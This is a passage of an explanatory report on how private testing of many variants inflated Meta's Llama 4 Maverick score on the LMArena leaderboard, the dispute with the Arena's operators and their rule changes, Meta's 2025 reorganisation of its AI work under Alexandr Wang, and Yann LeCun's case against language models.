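The last column uses the formula in the paper's appendix, the standard error times √(2 ln N). The formula is accurate only when N is enormous, and it overestimates the gain for any number of variants a company would realistically test. By either calculation, most of the gain comes from the first ten variants, and going from 10 to 100 adds only about 10 more points.

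### Cohere's experiments on the live leaderboard

The private variants' scores were secret, so Cohere's researchers tried the strategy themselves. In March 2025 they entered two copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other companies' models ranked between them on the leaderboard.

Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a difference of 17 is ordinary. The experiment is still informative, because a company exploits exactly such chance differences when it keeps the better score. But 17 points is the gap between the two copies' scores. A company that routinely kept the better of two such copies would gain only about 6 points on average over the model's true score.

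The researchers then entered two variants of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, in the Arena. Both had been finalists for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some of Cohere's internal benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is a little more than chance would usually produce at this precision, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant.

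Singh and colleagues also simulated the strategy with more variants, but the paper reports inconsistent results. The main text and the appendix give a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box at the start of the same chapter gives about 100 points from only 10. The two figures cannot come from the same simulation, since the best of 10 variants cannot on average beat the best of 20 drawn from the same population. The later version of the paper still contains both. The 100-point figure looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, because the appendix explains and repeats only the 50-point figure.

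Even the figure of 50 requires the simulated variants to differ in true quality by a typical spread of about 27 points. Cohere's 38-point gap is compatible with a spread of that size, but it comes from only one pair of models.

### Who gets the votes and the questions

Private testing also gives a company data, because it can keep every visitor request that the Arena sends to a model through the company's own servers. The share of prompts Cohere could collect rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. By that logic, testing 27 variants would have given Meta a detailed picture of what Arena visitors ask.

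The Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the sampled battles. Meta's "gaia" reached 18%, while the highest figure for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was about 3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

To measure how much such data help a model, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena conversations. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users.

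| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The improvement would equal roughly 200 Arena points under the formula that converts Arena scores into win rates. This does not mean human voters would produce the same gain, but the experiment shows that a model can get much better at one kind of test and no better at another. Having last month's questions helps particularly because people repeat them. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 came back word for word in January.

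The paper's last complaint is about retired models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned on old questions while visitors move on to new ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking. Open models disappeared more often than proprietary ones (88% to 89%, against 80%), but the gap is smaller than the paper's language about unfairness suggests.

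### The operators' reply

LMArena's operators rejected the paper almost at once. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, they argued that if private testing helps companies meet the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Their longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, thanked the researchers for some of their recommendations but disputed their main claims.

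In the most important dispute, LMArena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen how much their simulated variants differed in quality, and that this choice determined the result. It estimated the real benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. The two sides hardly disagree about equally good variants. For the same case, the paper's approximation gives 18 points and an exact calculation gives 14.

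Singh and colleagues do disagree with LMArena about variants that differ in quality. In their appendix, they argue that real variants are never identical, so the advantage of picking the best one remains however many votes are collected. If the variants' true scores have a typical spread of 20 points, they calculate that the best of 50 would score about 56 points above the average (47 would be more accurate). LMArena thinks a leaderboard should work this way, because companies find their best model and the public gets it.

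LMArena has the better argument when the company releases the winner. With a spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes per variant, about nine-tenths of the winner's lead would reflect a real preference among voters and the rest would be luck, so it's misleading to call the whole lead bias. But the strategy is still unfair to a competitor that enters only one variant because it doesn't know it may enter more. A second simulation in the paper shows how a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one in this way. LMArena's defence fails completely for Maverick, because the public never got the variant that won.

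LMArena pointed out that the two scores for Cohere's identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and complained that the researchers had left the margins out. The paper's text now includes them. LMArena was right that such a difference is only noise, but Singh and colleagues had chosen identical copies in order to measure noise.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. The comparison leaves out Meta. LMArena was also accused of not stating its policy, but it had published rules on private testing in March 2024. Willison (2024) quoted them that April, including the sentence "Model providers can test their unreleased models anonymously". The practice was therefore public, but in the same reply LMArena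 promised that future rules would explicitly allow several variants at once, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.

LMArena added that it had always published results only for publicly available models. This claim is hard to reconcile with the score of 1417 it displayed for Experimental Maverick, which nobody could download.

The dispute over open models' share of the leaderboard was mostly about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a claim that the share was only 8.8% and put it at 40.9%. The paper's current text gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for models with open weights but more restrictive licences, such as Llama. Together these come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

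LMArena's objection to the training experiment was stronger. ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so doubling a model's win rate there does not prove that its win rate in the Arena would double. The researchers had relied on ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with the Arena's human rankings, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena conversations. LMArena did not deny that it showed some models more often, and said it did so to give visitors a better experience.

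The researchers stood by their main findings. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, accepted the paper later in 2025, and Singh, Nan and colleagues kept both the count of private models and the experiments with Cohere's variants in their conference slides. The conference abstract no longer names Meta and instead refers to "one provider" that tested 27 variants before publishing a model that ranked second.

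Like Cohere, the Arena's operators have a commercial interest. They now sell evaluations to AI laboratories, according to the Arena's *FAQ*, and would gain little from a rule that drove those customers away.

### How much of Maverick's score was luck

Assuming that the variants were equally good gives a rough upper limit on how much luck added to Maverick's 1417. If all 27 private variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points above their true level on average. With all 43 variants, it would be about 22 points above. A standard error of 10 points is a high estimate if the Arena collected several thousand votes.

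Experimental Maverick beat Released Maverick by 144 points. Luck from choosing among many versions explains at most about 20 points, or a seventh of that gap. Even the lower estimate of the gap, 90 points, is more than four times what such luck could explain.

Selection could produce 144 points only if the variants' scores had a typical spread of about 72. Luck would not separate equal models by that much, so Meta would have had to build the variants differently, for example by training some to write longer and more cheerful answers, which is tuning. Nobody outside Meta knows what each codename stood for, so some of the 27 may also have been Scout or other models.

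So tuning must account for most of the gap, as Zuckerberg's explanation implies. The private tests were probably most useful to Meta as feedback. Its engineers could try a style, see how visitors voted, and adjust the next variant, which works much better than waiting for a lucky score.

### Picking a different variant for each test

Using different variants for different tests can raise the scores in a table of results even when luck plays no part. Suppose a company has three variants and tests each of them, without error, on mathematics, programming and conversation.

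| Variant | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 62 | 55 | 59 |
| C | 55 | 52 | 72 | 59.7 |
| Best score in each column | 70 | 62 | 72 | 68 |

If the company publishes the bottom row under one product name, readers will think it has a model that averages 68, but no variant averages more than 60. A customer who downloads variant A will find it 12 points worse than advertised at both programming and conversation.

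The company can fix this by choosing a variant first and then publishing all of that variant's scores, including the bad ones. More votes or more careful measurement would not help. Outsiders can check whether the company has done this by running every test on the model available to them. For Meta's three main academic benchmarks, the independent tests of Released Maverick rule out mixing on the scale of this example.

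### How the Arena's rules changed

LMArena has revised its rules several times since Maverick. On 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) published a version that expressly allowed companies to test several variants before release. If a company had tested more than 10 in parallel, the Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models from June and all the votes behind the leaderboard from July, so that anyone could recalculate it.

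The Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records other changes that followed. In July 2025 the operators began giving more weight to battles between models that appeared less often, which widened the published margins of error and produced more ties. In September they started removing votes from users with statistically odd voting patterns. They also introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that a company had tested anonymously before release. This label did not have the threshold of 10 variants, but it also had no stated number of new votes.

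The Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) contains the rule most directly relevant to Maverick. A company can now get a public score up to two weeks before it releases a model, but it must confirm in writing that the model in the Arena is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the Arena removes the score until it can retest the model.

By late October 2026, the Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also required listed models to be generally available worldwide, through open weights, a public API or a public service, unless they used the early-release route. As a model that only Meta could use, experimental Maverick would not qualify. A chat-tuned variant could qualify if Meta offered it in an app such as Meta AI, but people could then at least try the model that had earned the score.

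The operators have been much less willing to restrict private testing itself. The table compares the five recommendations Singh and colleagues made in April 2025 with the rules of October 2026.

| Recommendation | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score, with no withdrawals | Not adopted; companies get private results and may withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | No numerical limit, only the system's capacity |
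| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Give more battles to models whose scores are most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions |
| List all retired models publicly | Adopted |

Companies also don't have to disclose how many variants they tried. A reader who sees a "preliminary" score knows that the company tested the model in private, but can't tell whether that model was the only entry or the best of forty. The Arena also no longer promises in its 2026 rules to release all leaderboard votes, and its FAQ now offers only "a portion" of them.

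New votes do reduce the effect of luck, though perhaps more slowly than the operators imply. Suppose a variant scored highest of 27 equally good ones after 3,000 votes each, which would give it about 13 points from luck. If the Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes, about 8 of those points remain. The luck disappears immediately if the Arena counts only fresh votes, as it did on several leaderboards in July 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But fresh votes cannot remove the effect of tuning, because new visitors will like the same cheerful, well-formatted answers. To counter tuning, the Arena has to rely on its statistical adjustments for style and on the requirement that people can use the model they voted for.

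A cruder way to manipulate the Arena is to identify a hidden model from its answers and vote for it repeatedly. Huang et al. (2025) worked with the Arena's operators on defences against this, such as logins and tests to block automated voters, and concluded in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that they make an attack substantially more expensive. There is no evidence that Meta did anything like this, and these defences would not have stopped Experimental Maverick.

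Cheng et al. (2025), in *Position*, argue for a stricter kind of test alongside open benchmarks. Its organizers would keep renewing the bank of questions and publish details only after a delay, which would make it much harder to train on the questions. But a company could still enter thirty variants and advertise the best one unless the organizers also limited the number of entries or published all the results.

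## Zuckerberg's reorganisation of Meta's AI work, May to October 2025

By late August 2025, less than five months after Llama 4 came out, the people who had built it no longer controlled Meta's next flagship model. LeCun told the *Financial Times*, in remarks that The Decoder quotes, that Zuckerberg no longer trusted any of the people "involved in this" and had therefore "sidelined the entire GenAI organization". Memos and news reports from 2025 confirm much of the sidelining but offer far less evidence about why Zuckerberg did it.

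### Behemoth slips and the GenAI organisation splits

The first sign of trouble after the launch was the delay of Behemoth, the giant model Meta had used to train Maverick. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relays a mid-May *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta had postponed the model until June and then until "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve it substantially. Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

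On 27 May Chris Cox, the chief product officer, split the GenAI organisation in two. According to his memo, seen by Axios (*Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, 2025), Connor Hayes took over an AI products team responsible for the Meta AI assistant and AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The other unit, AGI Foundations, took over the Llama models and work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had run the whole GenAI organisation, now co-led this unit with Amir Frenkel. FAIR stayed separate, except for one multimedia team that moved to AGI Foundations.

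This reads like an ordinary corporate reshuffle, which does not fit well with LeCun's account. Seven weeks after the Arena controversy, Al-Dahle still led Llama, though he now had a co-leader and was no longer in charge of the products. No executive left and Meta cut no jobs. Cox wrote that he wanted to give each group "more ownership" and reduce its dependence on other teams. Axios noted that Meta had reorganised its AI teams in 2023 for much the same purpose.

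But Zuckerberg had already contacted Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, in April and said he wanted to work with him more closely. Goldman (2025), in *Alexandr Wang is now leading Meta’s AI dream team*, attributes this to a source familiar with the negotiations. Zuckerberg began inviting Wang to his houses in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto, and advisers noticed Zuckerberg citing Wang's opinions. Cox's arrangement lasted less than three months. It may have been a stopgap, or Cox may not have known how far the talks would go.

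### What Scale AI did and what Meta bought

Meta announced on 12 June that it was investing in Scale and hiring Wang. It paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake, which implies a value of about $29 billion for Scale. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale's 'AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) reported that Wang's own cash and equity in the deal came to more than $5 billion and that he would answer directly to Zuckerberg. Fortune (2025) reported that he kept his seat on Scale's board. Only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were to follow him to Meta.

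Scale's main business was labelling data, which means preparing the examples from which a model learns, for instance by marking the objects in a photograph, writing a good answer to a question or judging which of two answers is better. Scale recruited contractors around the world to do this work and sold the results to AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. Meta had been a customer since 2019 and had joined Scale's $1 billion funding round in 2024. The two companies had also worked with the US Department of Defense on Defense Llama, a military model based on Llama 3.

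Wang was 28, the son of two physicists at Los Alamos National Laboratory. He had left MIT after a year and founded Scale with Lucy Guo in 2016, when he was 19. He had built a very successful company and knew many of the people who ran the leading laboratories. He had not worked as an AI researcher, and Scale did not develop its own large language models. Zuckerberg later wrote to his staff that Scale had been "involved in the development of almost all leading models across the industry". This fairly describes Scale's work as a data supplier, but a reader could easily think Scale had a larger role.

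Wang's supporters did not think this mattered. Alex Ren, a venture investor with friends on the new team, told Goldman that Meta had been wrong to put scientists and product managers in charge of AI, and noted that OpenAI had done well under a businessman, Sam Altman. Sarah Guo, an investor whose pool house had been Scale's first office, said that Wang would listen to his researchers. LeCun later called Wang inexperienced in research, which is true as far as Wang's career shows. That inexperience doesn't settle whether he was a bad choice, because Llama 4 had disappointed people under leaders with much more experience of building models.

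Meta was paying for more than one man's services. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the two companies would also "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models". But Meta took on some risk by paying so much for a minority stake. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) warned that Scale's other customers might not want to share data with a company so close to a competitor. *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) explains that the structure had a legal advantage, because antitrust regulators find it harder to block an investment than an acquisition. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all used similar deals to hire the heads of AI start-ups.

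### The June memo and the hiring campaign

Zuckerberg told employees in a memo on 30 June that he was putting all of this work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Fortune (2025) obtained the memo and printed it in full. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything, and Zuckerberg promised a "personal" version for everyone. MSL took in the Llama and product teams, FAIR, and a new laboratory to develop the next generation of models. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software site GitHub, joined as Wang's partner and took charge of AI products and applied research.

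Zuckerberg wrote that he was excited about Llama 4.1 and 4.2 and that Meta was "committed to continuing to build out these models". He did not criticise the existing Llama team, but he left it with the current models and gave the most important job, developing the next generation, to the new laboratory. The laboratory would work "in parallel" and try to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". He said he would ask several people from the existing organisation to join it. He named 11 outside recruits and described each one's achievements, but he did not mention Al-Dahle, Frenkel or LeCun.

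Seven of the 11 people on the list had worked on OpenAI's models. By the memo's descriptions, eight had helped to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all released reasoning models, but Meta had not. The list suggests that Zuckerberg thought Meta lacked expertise in reasoning, and that he was not worried only about its reputation for honest scores.

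Meta offered extraordinary pay to recruit them, though most of the figures come from unnamed sources or from competitors. Altman, who was losing staff to Meta and had reason to make its offers look extravagant, said that it was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) describes sums of that size as whole pay packages, typically spread over several years. Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's team for large AI models, reportedly got $200 million over four years. Money was not always enough. Zuckerberg had earlier failed to buy two start-ups, Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity, and one venture investor wrote that he knew of three candidates who had chosen OpenAI or Anthropic over Meta.

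Even so, by mid-August Meta had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers from its rivals, including more than 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google. Glover (2025) cites these *Wall Street Journal* figures in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* Glover also reports growing tension between the newcomers and Meta's established researchers, some of whom threatened to quit. Meta then stopped hiring for MSL unless Wang personally approved an exception, and a spokesperson called the freeze "basic organizational planning".

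### The four groups of August

On 19 August Wang announced that MSL would have four groups. TBD Lab, short for "to be determined", would train Meta's largest models under Wang. FAIR would continue as the research laboratory. Friedman would run Products and Applied Research, and Aparna Ramani would run MSL Infra, which covered data centres and hardware. The table shows how control of the main areas had changed since the launch of Llama 4.

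| Work | Early April 2025 | After 27 May | After 19 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and its successors | GenAI organisation, under Al-Dahle | AGI Foundations, under Al-Dahle and Frenkel | TBD Lab, under Wang |
| AI products | GenAI organisation, under Al-Dahle | AI products team, under Hayes | Products and Applied Research, under Friedman |
| Long-term research | FAIR, under Joelle Pineau | FAIR, under Rob Fergus | FAIR, under Fergus |

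The plan abolished AGI Foundations. Glover reports that executives had criticised the unit over Llama 4's reception, and that its members were to move to the product, infrastructure and FAIR groups. TBD Lab was the only group not listed as a destination. This is the best evidence for LeCun's word "sidelined", since Wang was starting TBD Lab to build Meta's most advanced models and apparently had no general plan to include the people who had built the previous ones. Some may still have joined it, as Zuckerberg had suggested in June.

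Al-Dahle and Frenkel moved to "strategic MSL initiatives" and reported to Wang, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*. That phrase could describe almost any job, but Glover lists Frenkel as joint head of MSL Infra, which would be a substantial role. Hayes had already left AI to run Threads, Meta's rival to X. Zuckerberg probably would not have given Threads to someone he had lost confidence in, but Hayes had run AI products only since May and may have had little to do with Llama 4.

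Meta probably stopped work on Behemoth that summer too. Capital Brief noted a report in *The New York Times* that Meta would abandon the model after disappointing tests and that Wang's group would start a new one. Glover adds that the group was considering keeping the new model's weights closed. This would have broken with the open-release policy LeCun had fought for.

The Information, a technology news site, counted August's reorganisation as the fourth in six months, while ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* called it the third in three months. In the memo, Wang acknowledged that such changes "can be disruptive" but argued that getting the structure right would make Meta faster in the long run. By either count, people who worked on Llama had a new manager or a new unit every few weeks, which is unlikely to have helped them fix the model.

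### LeCun's new manager and a second chief scientist

LeCun had reported to Cox, but Smith recounts that he reported to Wang after the creation of MSL. Both managers answered to Zuckerberg, so LeCun was no further from the chief executive than before. The change mattered because Wang worked only on AI, was building a language model himself, and had the authority to decide what FAIR's research was for. Cox was responsible for all of Meta's products, and research was one concern among many.

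On 25 July Zuckerberg announced on Threads that he was appointing another chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, at MSL. Zhao had come from OpenAI in June, after working on the original ChatGPT and on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had helped to found the laboratory and had led its science from the start, and he presented the title as a formality. Unnamed sources told The Information, however, that Zhao had threatened to go back to OpenAI, and had even signed employment paperwork there, before Meta gave him the title to keep him. Sherwood News' *Tension emerges between Meta's AI teams* summarises that report.

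LeCun kept a chief scientist's title, but it now covered only FAIR. Wagner (2025) reports in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, citing a person familiar with the matter, that LeCun would stay at FAIR and report to Wang. He lost very little formal authority, because he had not directed FAIR since 2018 and had never run Llama. But he had been Meta's leading scientific voice on AI for most of his time there, and the division that contained FAIR now had a different chief scientist, who had made his reputation in language models.

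LeCun did not manage FAIR day to day. Joelle Pineau headed it until she left in May, and Rob Fergus, who had returned to Meta from Google DeepMind that spring, replaced her. ETCentric describes the August arrangement as joint, with Fergus handling operations and LeCun the long-term research. LeCun's formal duties had hardly changed, so the people who complained about his treatment were complaining mostly about his status and influence.

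### Staff, money and publishing at FAIR

Wang's August memo changed FAIR's purpose. He called the laboratory "an innovation engine for MSL" and wrote that Meta would try to build many of FAIR's ideas into TBD Lab's large training runs, according to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. This partly answered LeCun's complaint that Meta's product teams ignored FAIR's best work. But TBD Lab trained language models, so it would presumably most welcome research that could improve them, and LeCun's main research was on something else.

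In the autumn, The Information reported that Meta now also required an additional review before FAIR researchers could share their work outside the company. Two people described the new rule, and six said members of the laboratory saw it as a restriction on their freedom. Meta wanted FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time on publications that competitors could use. The report does not mention any paper being blocked, but the rule was a serious change for a laboratory that had used open research to attract people who could easily have become professors.

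In September, LeCun told colleagues that perhaps he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist, two of the same sources said. The Information links this to the publishing rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, which summarises the same article, adds that Zhao's appointment was part of the reason. Both explanations may well be true, and both involve changes made after April.

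Meta does not publish FAIR's budget, so whether the laboratory's funding was cut cannot be checked directly. The company as a whole planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly for AI, up from $28 billion in 2023. But Fortune (2025) wrote in its report on Meta's July earnings call that the superintelligence team would have "unparalleled compute". Former employees had already complained in April that FAIR got less computing power than the product teams, and now it had to compete with an even more favoured group.

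On 22 October, Meta cut about 600 of the several thousand jobs in MSL, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure unit, but not TBD Lab, which kept hiring. TBD Lab had recently recruited Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, who had reportedly turned down a $1.5 billion offer that summer. Wang told employees that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person would have more responsibility. Meta expected most of those affected to find other jobs in the company.

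Wang had moved the old Llama team into these same three units two months earlier. That fits LeCun's account, but they were the only parts of MSL outside TBD Lab, so any cut that spared Wang's own group would have fallen on them, whatever the reason for it. Axios didn't break down the 600 cuts by unit, so it isn't clear how many of those people had worked on Llama 4 or how many FAIR lost.

A few days later Meta moved Vishal Shah, who had led its virtual-reality work for four years, to run AI products under Friedman (Bloomberg, *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts*, 2025). Meta had again filled an important AI job from outside the old GenAI leadership.

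### Why Zuckerberg did it

The record supports LeCun well if by "this" he meant Llama 4 as a whole, but much less if he meant only the manipulated scores, as The Decoder's arrangement of his remarks implies.

Zuckerberg has never publicly given the scores as his reason for the reorganisation. At the end of April he defended his team on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and dismissed the leaderboard as easy to game. In his June memo he wrote about recruiting, computing power and the approach of superintelligence, but did not mention Llama 4's reception. On the July earnings call he talked about building an "elite, talent-dense team" and said that researchers were joining because Meta had everything it needed to build leading models. His statements don't confirm LeCun's claim, but chief executives rarely criticise their own staff in public, so his silence doesn't prove it wrong.

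Reporters who described Zuckerberg's private thinking mostly wrote about the performance of Meta's AI. Axios, which did not identify its source, reported in October that he had become concerned months earlier that Meta's AI work was not producing the necessary breakthroughs, and that this led to the reorganisation, the Scale deal and the hiring. Goldman's profile of Wang describes growing frustration that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind overtook Meta with each new release. But she also lists the allegedly inflated scores among the things that turned Llama 4 into a "crisis", along with the rushed launch, the lack of transparency and the lead of Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's.

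Llama 4 helps explain the timing of the reorganisation because it was supposed to close Meta's gap with OpenAI and did not. Competition alone can't explain it, since Meta had been behind since 2022 and had reorganised its teams in 2023 without spending billions on a new leader. DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, weakened Meta's position further by giving away a model that many developers preferred, when open weights had been Llama's great advantage. Meta then delayed Behemoth, a bigger Llama model, which ended the hope that it would soon make up for Llama 4.

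The benchmark affair probably mattered less to Zuckerberg than the weakness of the model. If he had been angry only about the scores, he could have replaced the people who approved them at almost no cost. Instead he paid for data, computing power and dozens of researchers who knew how to build reasoning models, all of which are remedies for a weak model. The affair may still have affected whom he was willing to trust, which could help to explain why he put outsiders in charge of the new laboratory and gave Al-Dahle no prominent role in it. But he might have made the same appointments just to get better models, so they don't show which motive was stronger.

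LeCun was in a good position to see the results of Zuckerberg's decision, but he had a less direct view of the reasons because he had not worked on Llama 4. In the quoted remarks, he does not say how he knew that Zuckerberg was upset. "Sidelined" is a reasonable word for what happened to the organisation that had built three generations of Llama, which had lost its leader, its name and its main task by the end of August. "Entire" is too strong, because the product teams survived under new managers, Hayes got a large job elsewhere, and Al-Dahle stayed at Meta through the summer.

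LeCun's explanation, that Zuckerberg was angry at the Llama team, doesn't account for what happened to FAIR. The laboratory had not built Llama 4 and had nothing to do with its scores, yet it lost independence, some of its freedom to publish and an unknown share of its staff. A decision to concentrate Meta's people and computing power on catching up in language models would explain how both groups were treated, and LeCun thought language models were the wrong thing to build.

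## The disagreement over language models and world models

LeCun thought that LLMs were useful, and in March 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he agreed that a whole industry could grow up around them. But he did not believe that they would lead to human-level intelligence. He thought that would require a system to understand the physical world, remember things for a long time, reason and plan, and that LLMs did these things very crudely or not at all.

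LeCun wanted to build a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of actions. For example, given the view through a windscreen and a small turn of the wheel, it should predict roughly what the driver will see next. He presented the idea at a company event in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out (Meta AI, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, 2022).

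His language became harsher as LLMs took over the field. In March 2024 LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, told an audience at Harvard that auto-regressive LLMs "are doomed". (An auto-regressive model produces one token at a time and adds each one to the text from which it predicts the next.) Meta released Llama 3 the following month. By May 2025, a month after Llama 4 came out, he was publicly advising researchers "Don't Work on LLMs", according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

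### What text leaves out

LeCun often compared an LLM's training text with what a small child sees. In early 2024 he put a typical LLM's training data at 10^13 tokens of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second:

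16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

On these figures, the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the LLM, and passed the LLM's total after about 300 hours awake. LeCun concluded that people learn most of what they know by watching and handling things. Meta later trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, which at two bytes each would reduce the ratio to about 25.

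Counting bytes is a poor way to measure knowledge. Fridman objected that language is highly compressed, so a page of text can contain far more wisdom than the same number of bytes of video. LeCun agreed but said this helped his case, because a system that learns by prediction needs redundant data, in which one part gives clues about another, and video is much more redundant than text. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the 50-to-1 ratio much less important, because the ratio doesn't measure how much a system can learn from each kind of data.

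Fridman also suggested that text implicitly contains a lot of physics. If enough people joke about dropped cups, a model can work out that cups fall and sometimes break. LeCun replied that people rarely write down what everybody learned as a baby. The limits of robots were better evidence for his side. LLMs could pass the bar exam, but no robot could clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can, and no system had learned to drive in 20 hours like a teenager. In a lecture that autumn, he said that existing systems understood the world less well than a house cat (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*).

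### Why not train an LLM on video?

The obvious answer for supporters of LLMs was to train the models on more than text. Meta trained Llama 4 on images and video as well as text. The usual method cuts a picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers like the one that represents a word. The model then processes words and squares together.

LeCun told Fridman that such additions were "basically hacks". His main objection was that predicting video is a different problem from predicting text. An LLM can't predict exactly which word comes next, but it can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, because the list is finite. A model can't do this for video, because nobody can list every possible frame. If a camera pans across a room, a model may predict a wall and a couch, but not the picture on the wall or the texture of the carpet. A model penalised for every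 wrong pixel uses most of its resources on details that nobody could have guessed. LeCun said he and his colleagues at FAIR had tried to learn from video in this way for about ten years, and he called the attempt to handle the missing details "a complete failure".

This is a good argument against models that have to generate every pixel. It is weaker against a model that takes in video and answers in words, which never has to draw the carpet. LeCun complained that these models used language "as a crutch". The model learns from the words what matters in the picture, so it doesn't learn to work this out without them, as a cat must. That may well limit how much physics the model learns, but many systems can be useful without learning that way.

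### Planning and the arrival of reasoning models

LeCun uses "planning" to mean imagining several courses of action, predicting where each would lead and choosing the one that best meets the goal. His favourite example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The traveller must get to the airport, which means finding a taxi, which means reaching the street, and so on down to the muscles that lift him out of his chair. LeCun granted that an LLM could write the upper levels of such a plan if its training included similar ones, but he didn't think it could handle an entirely new situation, or movements that people never describe in words. He admitted that nobody knew how to train any system to learn the right levels for itself, so this was a gap in his own programme too.

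LeCun also argued that an LLM does the same amount of computation for every token it produces. A person spends longer on a hard problem, but an LLM spends more computation on a question only if it writes a longer answer.

Six months later OpenAI released o1, which did write a longer answer. Developers train such reasoning models by rewarding attempts that end in a correct result. The model learns to spend more tokens, and therefore more computation, on harder problems. It can also abandon an approach that fails and try another. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In his Harvard slides, LeCun had listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as search engines among the things LLMs were not good for, but much of that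 list was out of date by the time he left Meta.

LeCun later took some account of this. In a conversation he published with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, he described systems in which an LLM produces many candidate answers and a separate network picks the best. Manyika remarked that this is a form of search, and LeCun agreed, but he said that such systems "are no longer pure LLMs".

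This is a large concession, because if an LLM with search added no longer counts as an LLM, the claim that LLMs are a dead end barely applies to the systems OpenAI and Google were building. LeCun had told Fridman that systems able to plan their answers would appear within a few years, but with a design "extremely different" from auto-regressive LLMs. He was right about the timing but apparently wrong about the design, since DeepSeek's openly released reasoning model still wrote one token after another. His point about where the method works is stronger. A computer can run a program or check a proof, so good attempts are easy to reward, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a robot's plan for clearing a table was sensible.

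### Do errors compound?

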